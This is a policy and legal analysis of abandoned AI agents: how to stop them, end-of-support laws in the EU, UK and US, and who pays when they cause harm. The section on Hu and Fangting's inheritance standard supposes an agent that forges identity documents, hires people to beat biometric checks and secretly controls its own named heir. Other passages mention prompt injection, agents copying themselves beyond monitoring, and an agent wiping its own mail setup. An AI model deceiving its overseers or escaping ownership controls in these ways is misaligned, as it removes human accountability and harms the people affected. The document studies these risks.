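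The FBI tested the command beforehand and reported that it did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect the contents of their files. The warrants limited the operation to computers in the United States and to fixed periods. Afterwards, the FBI notified owners through their internet providers. The operation did not clean infected USB drives, so those drives could infect the same computers again.

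### Why a working agent is harder to switch off

PlugX did nothing for the owners of the computers it ran on, but an orphaned agent may still do something useful, and someone with the right to install it did so. A court may also lack the power to authorize its removal, because the rule behind the PlugX warrants concerns computers that hackers have damaged. The rule might cover an agent that an attacker has taken over, but it probably doesn't cover one that sends customers out-of-date promises on its own.

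The FBI could also test one command and use it on thousands of nearly identical infections. But agents differ in their tools and tasks, and stopping one halfway through a payment may do more damage than stopping another. An outsider could try emailing the refund agent an instruction to shut itself down, but that is prompt injection, and the result could be as unexpected as when Ash wiped its mail setup to delete one email.

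The hardest part is showing that nobody is responsible for the agent, since an unanswered email proves little. How sure a company needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is orphaned, *H* the harm prevented by stopping an orphan, and *B* the loss from stopping an agent that somebody still needs. Stopping the agent does more good than harm on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or:

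*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping an orphaned refund agent prevents €4,000 of harm and stopping one that is still wanted costs €1,000. The payment company should then stop the agent if it is more than 20% sure that the agent is orphaned. If the agent also controls a greenhouse and a mistaken shutdown would cost €50,000, the company should be about 93% sure before stopping it. If the operator can undo the shutdown quickly and a mistake costs only €100, the threshold falls to about 2%. A company should therefore usually pause an agent before deleting anything, because a pause is easier to undo.

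A company may wait longer than this rule suggests, because it hears complaints from customers it wrongly cuts off, while strangers bear most of the harm from agents it leaves running. But if shutdowns were easy to request, a competitor could report an agent as abandoned when it is still maintained. The company should therefore try to reach the operator by more than one route, and let a wrongly suspended operator appeal to a person.

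### NIST's guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their limits. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. It defines an agent as a generative model with software that gives it tools, which would cover the refund agent. The news site SecurityWeek called such agents "rogue AI agents" in its report, Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

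The practices run from preparation to public reporting. Organisations should give agents only the access they need, use disposable computing environments where possible, and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They should look for any way an agent could keep itself running, especially by copying its model or using a model somewhere nobody monitors. They should also hold drills and verify that containment works before restarting an agent.

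This is good advice for an operator, but an orphaned agent has no operator to follow it. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. The NSA (2026) went further in its press release, urging all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

The document's definition of a control incident also leaves out much of what an orphaned agent might do. It covers only significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's limits, and it counts actions an attacker causes through prompt injection as instructed. The stranger's theft through the refund agent would therefore be an ordinary security incident rather than a control incident. The agent's misleading emails would probably not qualify as a control incident either, because its old instructions require it to send them.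 The NSA's press release uses a looser description, actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent, which could include those emails.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST's guidance does tell organisations to set up a channel for reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties, but these measures are voluntary and depend on the organisation that ran the agent. The criticism is right for victims of an orphaned agent, because nobody would read the reports they sent.

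### Terminate, free or inherit

An agent on a blockchain may have no host or payment company that can stop it, and even the person who launched it may be unable to extract its keys. Hu and Fangting point out that stopping The DAO, a single program on the Ethereum blockchain, required a disputed change to the whole network in 2016.

Hu and Fangting see three choices when an agent loses its owner: terminate it, free it, or let someone inherit it. Termination fails if there is no off switch, and a freed agent would answer to nobody. They therefore chose inheritance in their fictional standard, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They wrote the standard to find out how such a rule could fail.

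In the story, a registry records the owner's death and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. Parts of this resemble a real 2025 proposal for Ethereum, which would let people leave digital tokens to an heir after an announced death and a waiting period. Unlike the tokens, though, an agent would go on trading in the meantime.

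Hu and Fangting then attacked their own rule, using language models to help play both sides. In the first attack, someone bribes the people who certify deaths, so that a living owner loses her agents. In another, someone hides an owner's death and keeps control of her agents with the old keys. In the worst attack, somebody has a reason to murder the owner, because her agents change hands automatically when she dies.

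The defenders add more witnesses, waiting periods, a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object, and stricter checks that an owner is human. In the last move, an agent buys false identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks for it, and names an heir that it secretly controls. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to that heir, and the records show a human owner who does not exist.

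Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest has no stable end, because every stronger identity check gives the agent a reason to find a better forgery. Their argument is game-theoretic, and nobody has shown that a real agent could carry out the whole plan. A forgotten agent with an ordinary task would have little reason to try. Agents on an open blockchain can also ignore the standard altogether, which is a simpler and more immediate weakness. The same forgery could also defeat the registry of A-corps if the registry accepted false owners.

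Outsiders who cannot stop an agent can still isolate it. Issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, can freeze the agent's holdings. Websites can remove the agent from their listings, and data services can refuse its requests. Hu and Fangting compare this to controlling an invasive species at the border. Isolation would work best on an agent that needs those services to pay for its computing, and poorly on one with years of savings in other currencies.

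### What remains after shutdown

After the refund agent stops, somebody still has to revoke its keys at each company that issued them. The memory file is harder to deal with, because deleting it would protect customers' personal details but destroy evidence of who received false refunds. A host could keep a locked copy for a fixed period in case a liquidator or the police ask for it.

Other systems may also depend on the agent. Once it is switched off, an accounting program that reads its list of refunds every night may treat an empty list as a day without refunds. Customers with unfinished claims need a notice telling them where to go instead.

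Some effects last much longer. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title for what an AI system leaves behind in an organisation, and distinguishes six kinds: lost trust, unresolved responsibility, lost human skills, distorted data, altered procedures and lasting disadvantage for the people it harmed. The strongest example is a risk-scoring program that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to look for childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and during that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

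The Dutch program was not an agent, and officials' decisions also contributed to the harm, so the case doesn't show how much damage a small business agent would leave behind. Frimpong's other main example is weaker. Amazon dropped a hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but Frimpong acknowledges that there is no public evidence on whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards.

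Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system, which includes preserving a record of its decisions, letting people contest them, and naming someone who remains responsible. Frimpong thinks organisations would adopt it if regulators or large customers required it. After the travel firm closes, only the liquidator is likely to do any of this, and the liquidator may also sell the customer records to another travel company. If the sale includes the agent's notes, the honest customer whose booking the agent could not find may still have a false claim on file with a company that never ran the agent.

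## Should the law require an end date or a minimum support period?

Laws on ageing technology can require a maker to keep a product secure for a minimum time, require the maker to tell buyers when that support will end, or require an owner to remove the product afterwards. People often confuse these three duties. A minimum support period prolongs maintenance, but only a duty to remove the product ends its use. A router that has five years of guaranteed fixes but stays plugged in for ten is unprotected for half that time. The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a law that illustrates one of these duties, but none of those laws would make anyone switch off the travel firm's refund agent.

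### The European Union's support period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Makers must deal with security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless they expect it to be used for less time. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of industrial equipment that runs for 15 to 20 years and needs support for that long.

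The maker must also tell buyers the month and year support ends and, if the product can display a notice, show users one when that happens. Security updates should install automatically by default where practical. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, which would help a liquidator who finds an old agent and wants to patch it. A maker that closes down has to warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users, but nobody has to take over the fixes.

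Part of the act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. The support period and most other duties start on December 11, 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the act "changes no obligation and no date", according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a page from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission did propose giving standards bodies two more months to finish the technical standards due in 2026.

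Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the support period unless somebody substantially modifies them later. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, treats every copy of a software version as placed on the market on the day the maker first offers that version, and minor updates don't change that date. The final guidance takes the same approach. A company that releases an agent program in November 2027 and makes only modest changes could therefore still be selling it in 2030 with no duty to support it.

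### Which agents the European act covers

Whether the act covers an agent depends mainly on where its software runs. An agent that a customer buys, downloads and runs is a product with a support period. An agent that runs on the seller's servers and is used through a browser is generally a service outside the act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the July guidance.

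DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that other EU security laws already cover such services, notably NIS2 for digital providers and DORA for financial firms. But NIS2 generally covers only medium-sized and larger cloud companies, so a start-up with 20 staff and modest revenue could fall outside both the act and NIS2. This gap is less serious than it looks because agents on a start-up's own servers stop running when those servers are shut down.

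Many agents combine downloaded software with an online service. If the agent's maker also developed the service and the agent can't work without it, the service counts as part of the product. A model supplied by an unrelated company isn't part of the product. The maker might therefore have to provide security fixes for five years, even if the agent's model becomes unavailable after 16 months. The act requires the maker to handle security flaws throughout the five years but not to replace the model.

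A maker could also argue for a much shorter support period. The act lets makers take into account how long outside suppliers support the components that provide a product's core functions, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes five years as "the default, not a floor". The maker of an agent built around one model version might claim that nobody will use the agent after that version is retired. The claim would be weak if the user could switch models by changing a setting. The Commission can set a minimum period for a type of product if makers' choices prove too short.

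An individual who publishes an agent for free has no duties under the act, even if they also sell a paid version. Asking for donations does not normally change this. A company that publishes a free version alongside a paid one has lighter duties for the free version, such as having a security policy, and authorities cannot fine it for breaching them. The act therefore does little to protect a hobbyist whose mail-sorting agent depends on a volunteer's abandoned code.

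The act may help volunteers indirectly. A company that sells a product containing their code must fix the flaws it finds there, report them to the volunteers and, where appropriate, share the fix. But if a framework's only maintainer has stopped working on it, there may be nobody to accept the fix and publish it for other users.

The act also does not cover software that an organisation writes for its own use. This exempts the finance analyst's unreported workflow, although such workflows are among the most likely to be forgotten.

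The act is also hard to apply to prompt injection. Makers must address flaws "without delay", but no known patch fully prevents an agent from obeying planted text. Orrick explains that makers have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and may have to change what the product does if they cannot. For example, the maker of a refund agent could have to stop it from paying without a person's approval. That change would probably protect customers better than another filter, and it would still work after people stopped maintaining the agent.

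### Britain's disclosure rule

Since April 29, 2024, the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023) have required makers of connected consumer devices to publish a support period with an end date. The information must be free and understandable to someone without technical knowledge. If the maker advertises the product on its own website, it must display the period there as prominently as the product's main features. The maker may extend the period but not shorten it.

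The regulations set no minimum support period. A maker could comply by publishing a period of three months, leaving it to buyers to avoid the product. Disclosure at the time of sale also gives the owner no reminder six years later, when the router still works but the packaging is gone.

The rule would cover an agent built into a smart speaker, because the rule extends to software that a device needs for its intended purpose. It would not cover an agent that somebody downloads to a laptop, because the agent is not a device and the regulations exempt laptops and desktop computers. It would not cover the refund agent either, because a contractor built it for a business.

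Even a perfect disclosure rule would help little once an agent has lost its operator, because nobody is left to read the end-of-support date. But it could help earlier. If the contractor had told the travel firm when support would end, the office manager might have asked who would install patches after the contract ended.

### The American order to remove old equipment

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which makes civilian federal agencies get rid of unsupported "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls that connect their networks to the internet. Agencies first had to update any device for which a supported version existed, unless the update would disrupt essential work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, describes the later deadlines, which fall on these dates:

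- By May 5, 2026, agencies had to report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported models they were using.
- By February 5, 2027, they must remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then.
- By August 5, 2027, they must remove every other unsupported edge device they have identified.
- By February 5, 2028, they must have a continuous process that finds ageing devices and removes them before support ends.

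It is too early to know whether the order works. Only its reporting deadline has passed, and neither CISA nor the agencies seem to have published how many agencies met it. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance because the list of devices is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it works with the White House budget office to track their progress, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

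An earlier order gives a reason to check agencies' reports. In September 2025, after hackers exploited new flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA's *ED 25-03* required agencies to disconnect unsupported ones and upgrade the rest. That November, CISA said some devices that agencies had reported as patched were still running vulnerable software.

Unlike the European and British laws, the directive places the duty on the user of the equipment. Agencies must pay for the replacements, and some will have to replace whole systems. The advantage is that CISA does not need the maker to cooperate, or even to still exist.

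The order does not cover the refund agent or most other agents, because it concerns equipment that directs network traffic. It also exempts cloud services that agencies buy through the government's approved marketplace. A similar order could work for AI agents inside a government agency, where somebody remains responsible after an employee leaves. Agencies would list their agents, remove those with no named operator or no security fixes, and keep searching for new ones. Such an order would not work for a firm that has closed, because nobody would be left to carry it out.

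### What the EU AI Act requires after deployment

Most of the continuing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. The provider must monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

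These duties would make it harder for a bank to leave a loan-screening agent unattended, but they don't require an end date. They also work only while the provider and the user still exist. They were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for systems like these.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply to a high-risk AI system that is also a downloadable product. If the maker meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and documents this, the system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Neither law requires anyone to switch the system off when support ends.

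The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act mainly requires that customers can tell they are dealing with an AI system. That duty may fall on the travel firm rather than the contractor, because the firm had the agent built and put it into service under its own name.

### The refund agent under these rules

Suppose the contractor delivers the refund agent in January 2028, after the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The contractor would probably count as its maker, because the act covers products made to order for a business. The two sides could agree that the firm will pay for security updates, which are otherwise free. But the end of the maintenance contract would not by itself end the contractor's duty to handle flaws.

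This would help in the months before the firm closed, when nobody installed the volunteers' patches. Under the act, the contractor would have to deal with flaws in the volunteers' code too, and should normally set security updates to install automatically. A small contractor might struggle to keep this up until January 2033 for one former client. The act exempts very small makers from some fines for sending the 24-hour warning late, but not from the support period.

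The act does much less after the firm closes. Automatic updates might stop an attacker from taking over the server through an old flaw, but they would not stop the stranger's false notice, which would work just as well on fully patched software. The end-of-support notice would appear in 2033, probably long after the host had wiped the server.

| Law | Who must act | What happens when support ends | Does it reach the refund agent? |
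|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker | The maker notifies users if possible; use may continue | Probably, if the contractor supplies it after the start date |
| UK product security regulations | Maker | Use may continue | No, because they cover consumer devices |
| US directive 26-02 | Federal agency using the device | The agency removes the device | No |
| EU AI Act | Provider and user | It sets no end date | Yes, but mainly to tell customers that it is AI |

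If an employee rather than a contractor had built the agent, even the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply. If the firm had subscribed to an online refund service, the seller would owe no support period under the act but would probably cut off the agent when the firm stopped paying. The worst gap is in the coverage of agents that a firm builds for itself and runs on a prepaid server.

### Arguments over a compulsory end date

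A sunset requirement is a rule that a system must stop by a set date or when a stated condition is met. Its main advantage for agents is that it limits neglect without anyone having to detect it. Today, a payment company that wants to stop a suspicious agent has to judge whether somebody still needs it. If the agent's authority ended on a known date, the company would only have to check whether that date had passed. A deadline also makes the operator decide whether the agent is still worth keeping.

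A distant end date would achieve little, however. Under a three-year limit, an orphaned agent could run for another 18 months on average, and most agents on a fixed version of a rented model would stop sooner anyway. The limit would mainly affect agents that run on local models or upgrade automatically.

Fixed end dates can also force people to shut down systems that work well and that they need. Morabito and Tatipamula warn that frequent upgrades to robots and other physical agents raise the cost of maintenance and recertification, and that replacing the machines early is expensive too. If a hospital had to retire a delivery robot after three years, it might buy a new one or have staff carry the supplies, and neither would make patients safer if the old robot was still secure.

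Compulsory reviews would cost small suppliers more per customer than large ones. If renewing an agent's approval took €2,000 of legal and technical work a year, a company with 10,000 customers would spend 20 cents on each, while a contractor with five would spend €400. Many firms of the travel agent's size would then switch to the large company. That might reduce the number of abandoned agents, because a large platform can track its customers' agents, but it would also expose more businesses to the same flaw.

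Volunteers could not meet such a requirement. People who publish agent software for free do not know who runs it and earn nothing from it to pay for reviews. If the law made them responsible for every copy, many would probably stop publishing, and existing copies would lose their only source of fixes.

Linking the end date to the end of support would make people stop using an agent when nobody will patch it any more, but it would also give the maker a way to force customers to buy a replacement, because the maker chooses the support period, within limits. The law should therefore not let a maker's decision to end support automatically switch off a customer's agent. The American directive avoids this problem because a government agency, which has no products to sell, orders the removal.

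### Postponing the end of Windows 10

Any deadline that affects enough people is likely to come under pressure. Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and ended standard support for it on October 14, 2025, a date it had announced long before. The web-traffic company StatCounter estimated that about 40% of Windows computers were still using it. Many of them could not run Windows 11, which needs newer hardware, and consumer groups accused Microsoft of turning working computers into waste.

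Microsoft kept the date but sold businesses security fixes for up to three more years, at $61 per computer for the first year and with the price doubling each year, or $427 for all three. For the first time, it also offered consumers an extra year. Americans could pay $30 or get it free by backing up their settings to Microsoft's cloud. After a consumer group objected, Microsoft dropped the backup condition in Europe.

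The Windows 10 case is good evidence that a company will soften a deadline when many customers cannot meet it. It is weaker evidence about compulsory end dates, because the computers kept working whether or not their owners paid. Extending support also made those computers safer by providing fixes they would otherwise have missed. Postponing the removal of an orphaned agent would increase the risk, because the agent would keep its access for longer with nobody watching it.

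Two features of the Windows extensions would be useful in a law on agents. Businesses with a real need could pay for more time, but the doubling price gave them a growing reason to move. The extensions also had a limit, so businesses could plan for the day they ran out. But Microsoft set a single date for hundreds of millions of people, which gave campaigners a large and angry public. If each agent had its own date, few operators would face a deadline in the same week, and they would have less reason to lobby for a general delay.

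### The five-year satellite rule

Satellite rules are a closer model for a law on agents, because a dead satellite can harm others for decades and its owner gains nothing by removing it. Zittrain compared abandoned agents to space junk for the same reason. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, adopted a rule requiring satellites in low Earth orbit to leave orbit within five years of finishing their missions, down from a guideline of 25 years.

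The five years begin when the mission ends, so a satellite that still works can stay up. The operator must also explain how it will dispose of the satellite before it gets a licence, while it still has money and a reason to cooperate with the regulator. Many operators choose an orbit low enough for the upper atmosphere to drag the satellite down within a few years, even if its electronics fail or its owner goes bankrupt.

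The rule covers satellites launched after September 29, 2024, so none can miss the five-year deadline before late 2029. There is some evidence that the commission will enforce disposal plans. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite well short of the disposal height it had promised, though that satellite was in a much higher orbit than those the rule covers. Dish had found too late that the satellite was nearly out of fuel. The fine was small for a company of that size, and the satellite stayed where it was.

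Agents do not need a launch licence, and requiring one for every mail-sorting program would be excessive. The closest equivalent is when a company issues a key that lets a program pay people or read customers' records. That company is usually easy to identify, and it can enforce a deadline after the operator has gone. Payment companies already answer to financial regulators, who could add such a condition to their existing rules.

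### An end date that moves

A legal end date that moves forward each time a responsible person confirms that they still want the agent answers most of the objections. The law would require companies that issue powerful keys to make them expire a set time after the last confirmation, such as 90 days. This would make the lease compulsory for agents that can do the most harm and leave it optional for the rest.

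A useful agent could then run for twenty years, as long as somebody kept renewing its access. The hospital could keep its robot, provided the robot stopped safely when a renewal was missed. Volunteers would have no new duties, because the rule would apply to access keys rather than published code. A contractor with five clients would not need a yearly legal review, and each client would spend a few minutes on a renewal.

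The rule would also apply after the firm closed, because the payment company would enforce it. The liquidator could renew the key for a short time if customers still needed refunds.

But a payment company cannot easily tell whether a key belongs to an agent or to an ordinary accounting program. The simplest rule would cover every long-lasting key that lets a program send money, but it would burden many businesses that have no agents. If each renewal took $20 of staff time, renewing 50 keys four times a year would cost a company $4,000. Requiring customers to declare which keys their agents use would be cheaper, but careless operators are the least likely to declare them. A regulator could start with keys that can pay new recipients, where a mistake costs the most, and extend the rule if abandoned agents caused enough harm using other keys.

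The minimum support period would still be necessary. An office manager who renews a key every 90 days may not know that the agent's software is three years out of date. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with that problem for products sold after 2027, and a moving end date would deal with agents whose operators have disappeared. Neither would cover an agent that runs on its owner's computer and pays its expenses in cryptocurrency, because no company issues the keys it depends on.

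## Who pays when an abandoned agent does harm?

When an abandoned agent does harm, the victim will probably bear the loss. They can try to sue the operator, the developer, the host or the model provider, but the operator has usually gone and the others can often argue that they did nothing wrong. An end date can limit how long the agent runs, but it does not compensate anyone already harmed. Money set aside while the operator still exists could help, although the bonds that American oil companies post for cleaning up their wells have covered only a small part of the cost.

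### One customer's claim

Suppose a customer of the travel firm cancelled a €900 hotel booking in time for a full refund. The claim is above the refund agent's €500 limit, so every Monday the agent emails the customer to say the firm is still reviewing it, even though the firm closed months ago. By the time the customer finds out, it is too late to dispute the payment with the bank.

To recover the money in court, the customer has to show that somebody breached a duty to them or supplied a defective product, and that this caused the loss. The customer then has to find that person or company and collect from them.

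| | Duty to the customer? | Fault or defect? | Did it cause the loss? | Can the customer find them? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (travel firm) | Yes, under the booking contract | Yes, it left the agent sending false emails | Probably | Yes, until the firm is dissolved | Barely, if at all |
| Developer (contractor) | Doubtful, with no contract between them | Arguably, because the agent never checks that the manager exists | Arguably, though the firm stopped supervising the agent | Probably, from the firm's records | Perhaps, if insured |
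| Host | Probably not | Hard to show without an earlier warning | Weakly, because it only ran the server | Yes | Yes |
| Model provider | Probably not | Hard to show, because the model followed its instructions | Weakly | Only with the firm's or host's help | Yes |

The customer's case is strongest against the firm, which is insolvent, and weakest against the companies that could pay. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose the customer has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the first four steps against the firm, and its liquidator pays creditors five cents in the euro. The claim is then worth 0.8⁴ × 5% × €900, or about €18. If the customer has a 20% chance of proving that the host owed a duty, a 20% chance of proving fault and a 50% chance of proving causation, the claim against the host is also worth €18. Few people would go to court for that sum.

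The closest decided case involved Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the case as an example of software promising a price its owner did not want to offer.

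The same reasoning would make the travel firm responsible for its agent's emails. But Air Canada was solvent, easy to find and still in business. No court appears to have decided a claim about an AI agent whose operator was no longer around.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

In the European Union, a victim can claim compensation for some kinds of harm without proving carelessness. Under the revised product liability directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the victim must prove only a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive treats software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet, as a product. A business that builds an agent for its own use can also count as the manufacturer. The directive therefore covers online services and in-house agents that the Cyber Resilience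 Act leaves out.

However, it would not help the customer who lost €900. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Lost money alone does not count (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and neither does a breach of privacy. A published attack like MJ Rathbun's would count only if it made the victim ill. Victims can still claim for other losses under national law, but they usually have to prove fault or a broken contract.

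The directive would matter more if an attacker took over the refund agent's server through an old flaw and used it to email customers a file that destroyed their family photographs. The contractor would normally have a defence if the agent was safe at delivery and became defective later. That defence fails if the defect is a missing security update and the product is still within the manufacturer's control. The attacker's part in the damage would not reduce the contractor's liability to the victims.

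Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, directly or through somebody else. A contractor whose program still fetches updates automatically would probably meet that test, while one who had handed over every password and update channel might not. The contractor also has a defence if they supplied the update and the office manager never installed it.

This could give manufacturers a reason to cut off their own access when a contract ends, which would make abandoned agents less safe. The Cyber Resilience Act's support period counters that incentive. If the contractor broke any of the act's security requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, a court would presume the agent defective unless the contractor proved otherwise.

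The victims might also sue the model provider, because the directive covers makers of defective components. They would have to show that the model itself was defective, which would be difficult if the attacker came in through a flaw in the loop. They would face the same problem with the host, because it is hard to call a server defective when it does what its customer ordered.

### Volunteers, time limits and proof

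The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The volunteers who wrote the refund agent's loop would therefore owe the victims nothing under it, but the contractor who built a commercial product from their code would be liable for the product's defects. If a hobbyist runs a free agent at home and it destroys a neighbour's files, the neighbour would have no one to claim from under the directive and would have to prove that the hobbyist was negligent.

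A victim has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. This helps when the operator is hard to identify. But the right to compensation ends ten years after the product first reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If the contractor delivered the agent in January 2028, most claims would end in January 2038, whether or not the victim had found the contractor. Few agents on rented models will last that long, but a robot or an agent with a local model might.

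Under the directive, a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if the AI system made the change itself through continuous learning.

Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. These rules would be valuable against a large software company but much less so against a dissolved firm, because a victim who wins still cannot collect from a firm with no money, and the host may already have wiped the agent's log.

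### When the directive applies

The new rules cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. A correction moved the start date up from December 10, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, says that a later substantial modification or update may bring an old product under the new rules. A routine security patch should not, because the directive separates ordinary updates from substantial modifications.

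Member states have to write the directive into their own laws by the same date. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only early steps, and five with no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the closest to finishing. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

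If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim there normally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed rules that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, including some over financial losses, but it withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it does not help the travel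 firm's customer.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

In the United States, a victim without a contract would usually sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to manage their property with ordinary care. An operator who left an agent running with a payment key and never checked on it would be an obvious defendant.

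American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. They make exceptions, for example when a business gives a customer false information. The €900 claim might succeed against the travel firm under that exception. It would be harder to win against the contractor, who never told the customer anything.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from the state's labour federation and opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet.

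The law would prevent the contractor from blaming the refund agent, much as the tribunal prevented Air Canada from blaming its chatbot. But the contractor could still argue that the firm's failure to supervise the agent caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen it. A host that only rents out a server may not have "used" the AI. The law also does not give the victim someone else to sue when the operator has disappeared.

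American courts have not resolved whether AI software is a product. If it is, victims could sue over a defect without proving negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the parties settled in early 2026 before trial.

Some lawyers would treat an AI agent like a human agent, so that its employer or client, the "principal", answers for what it does within its authority. Desai and Riedl think this fits software poorly. They instead use the law to identify problems that engineers should prevent, partly through the interfaces agents need to reach other systems. An abandoned agent shows why this may work better. A human agent's authority normally ends when they learn that the principal has died, and most would then stop. The refund agent gets no such notice, but the payment company can reject its requests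 through the interface.

### Terms that put the loss on the user

Contracts often determine who bears a loss before anyone goes to court. Model providers' standard terms usually make business customers responsible for how they use the model and limit what the provider can owe them, often to a year's fees. If the travel firm paid $30 a month for its model, it could recover at most $360 under such a limit. Free software licences usually exclude liability altogether.

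Banks have begun to take a similar position. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses. The bank may therefore refuse to refund a mistaken payment made by a bill-paying agent that a customer set up and forgot. That customer could have cancelled the agent, so the rule gives people a reason to keep track of their agents. It is harsher on a widow who discovers months after her husband's death that his agent has been paying a fraudster.

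These terms bind only the people who agreed to them. The travel firm's customers never signed the model provider's contract, so its liability limit would not normally stop them from suing the provider. The EU directive also bars companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract.

A contract may require the travel firm to repay the provider for any damages the provider has to pay because of the firm's agent, but that promise is worth little once the firm has closed. If courts made providers pay for harm done by abandoned agents, the providers could not recover the money from the firms that caused the harm and would have to spread the cost over their other customers.

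### When there is nobody left to sue

While a liquidator is winding up the travel firm, the customer can claim alongside the firm's other creditors. Afterwards the firm no longer exists, though some laws extend the time for suing it. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, people can generally sue a company for three years after it dissolves. But a judgment against a company with no assets is worthless, and owners rarely have to pay a company's debts themselves.

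The agent may also cause harm after the firm has closed. The liquidator might then be liable for knowingly leaving it running, but would have a good defence if nobody had told them about the server.

In other cases the victim cannot identify the operator or prove which agent acted. If a stranger has taken over the firm's expired domain, an email from the old refunds address could come from the stranger even if the agent is still running. Two agents with the same name could also use different models and have different operators.

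Courts have occasionally found ways around this problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, even though she could not tell which one had made the pills. Each would owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. This worked because the pills were essentially identical. The same approach would suit harm from a flaw in shared software better than harm from a refund agent's decisions, which depend on one firm's instructions.

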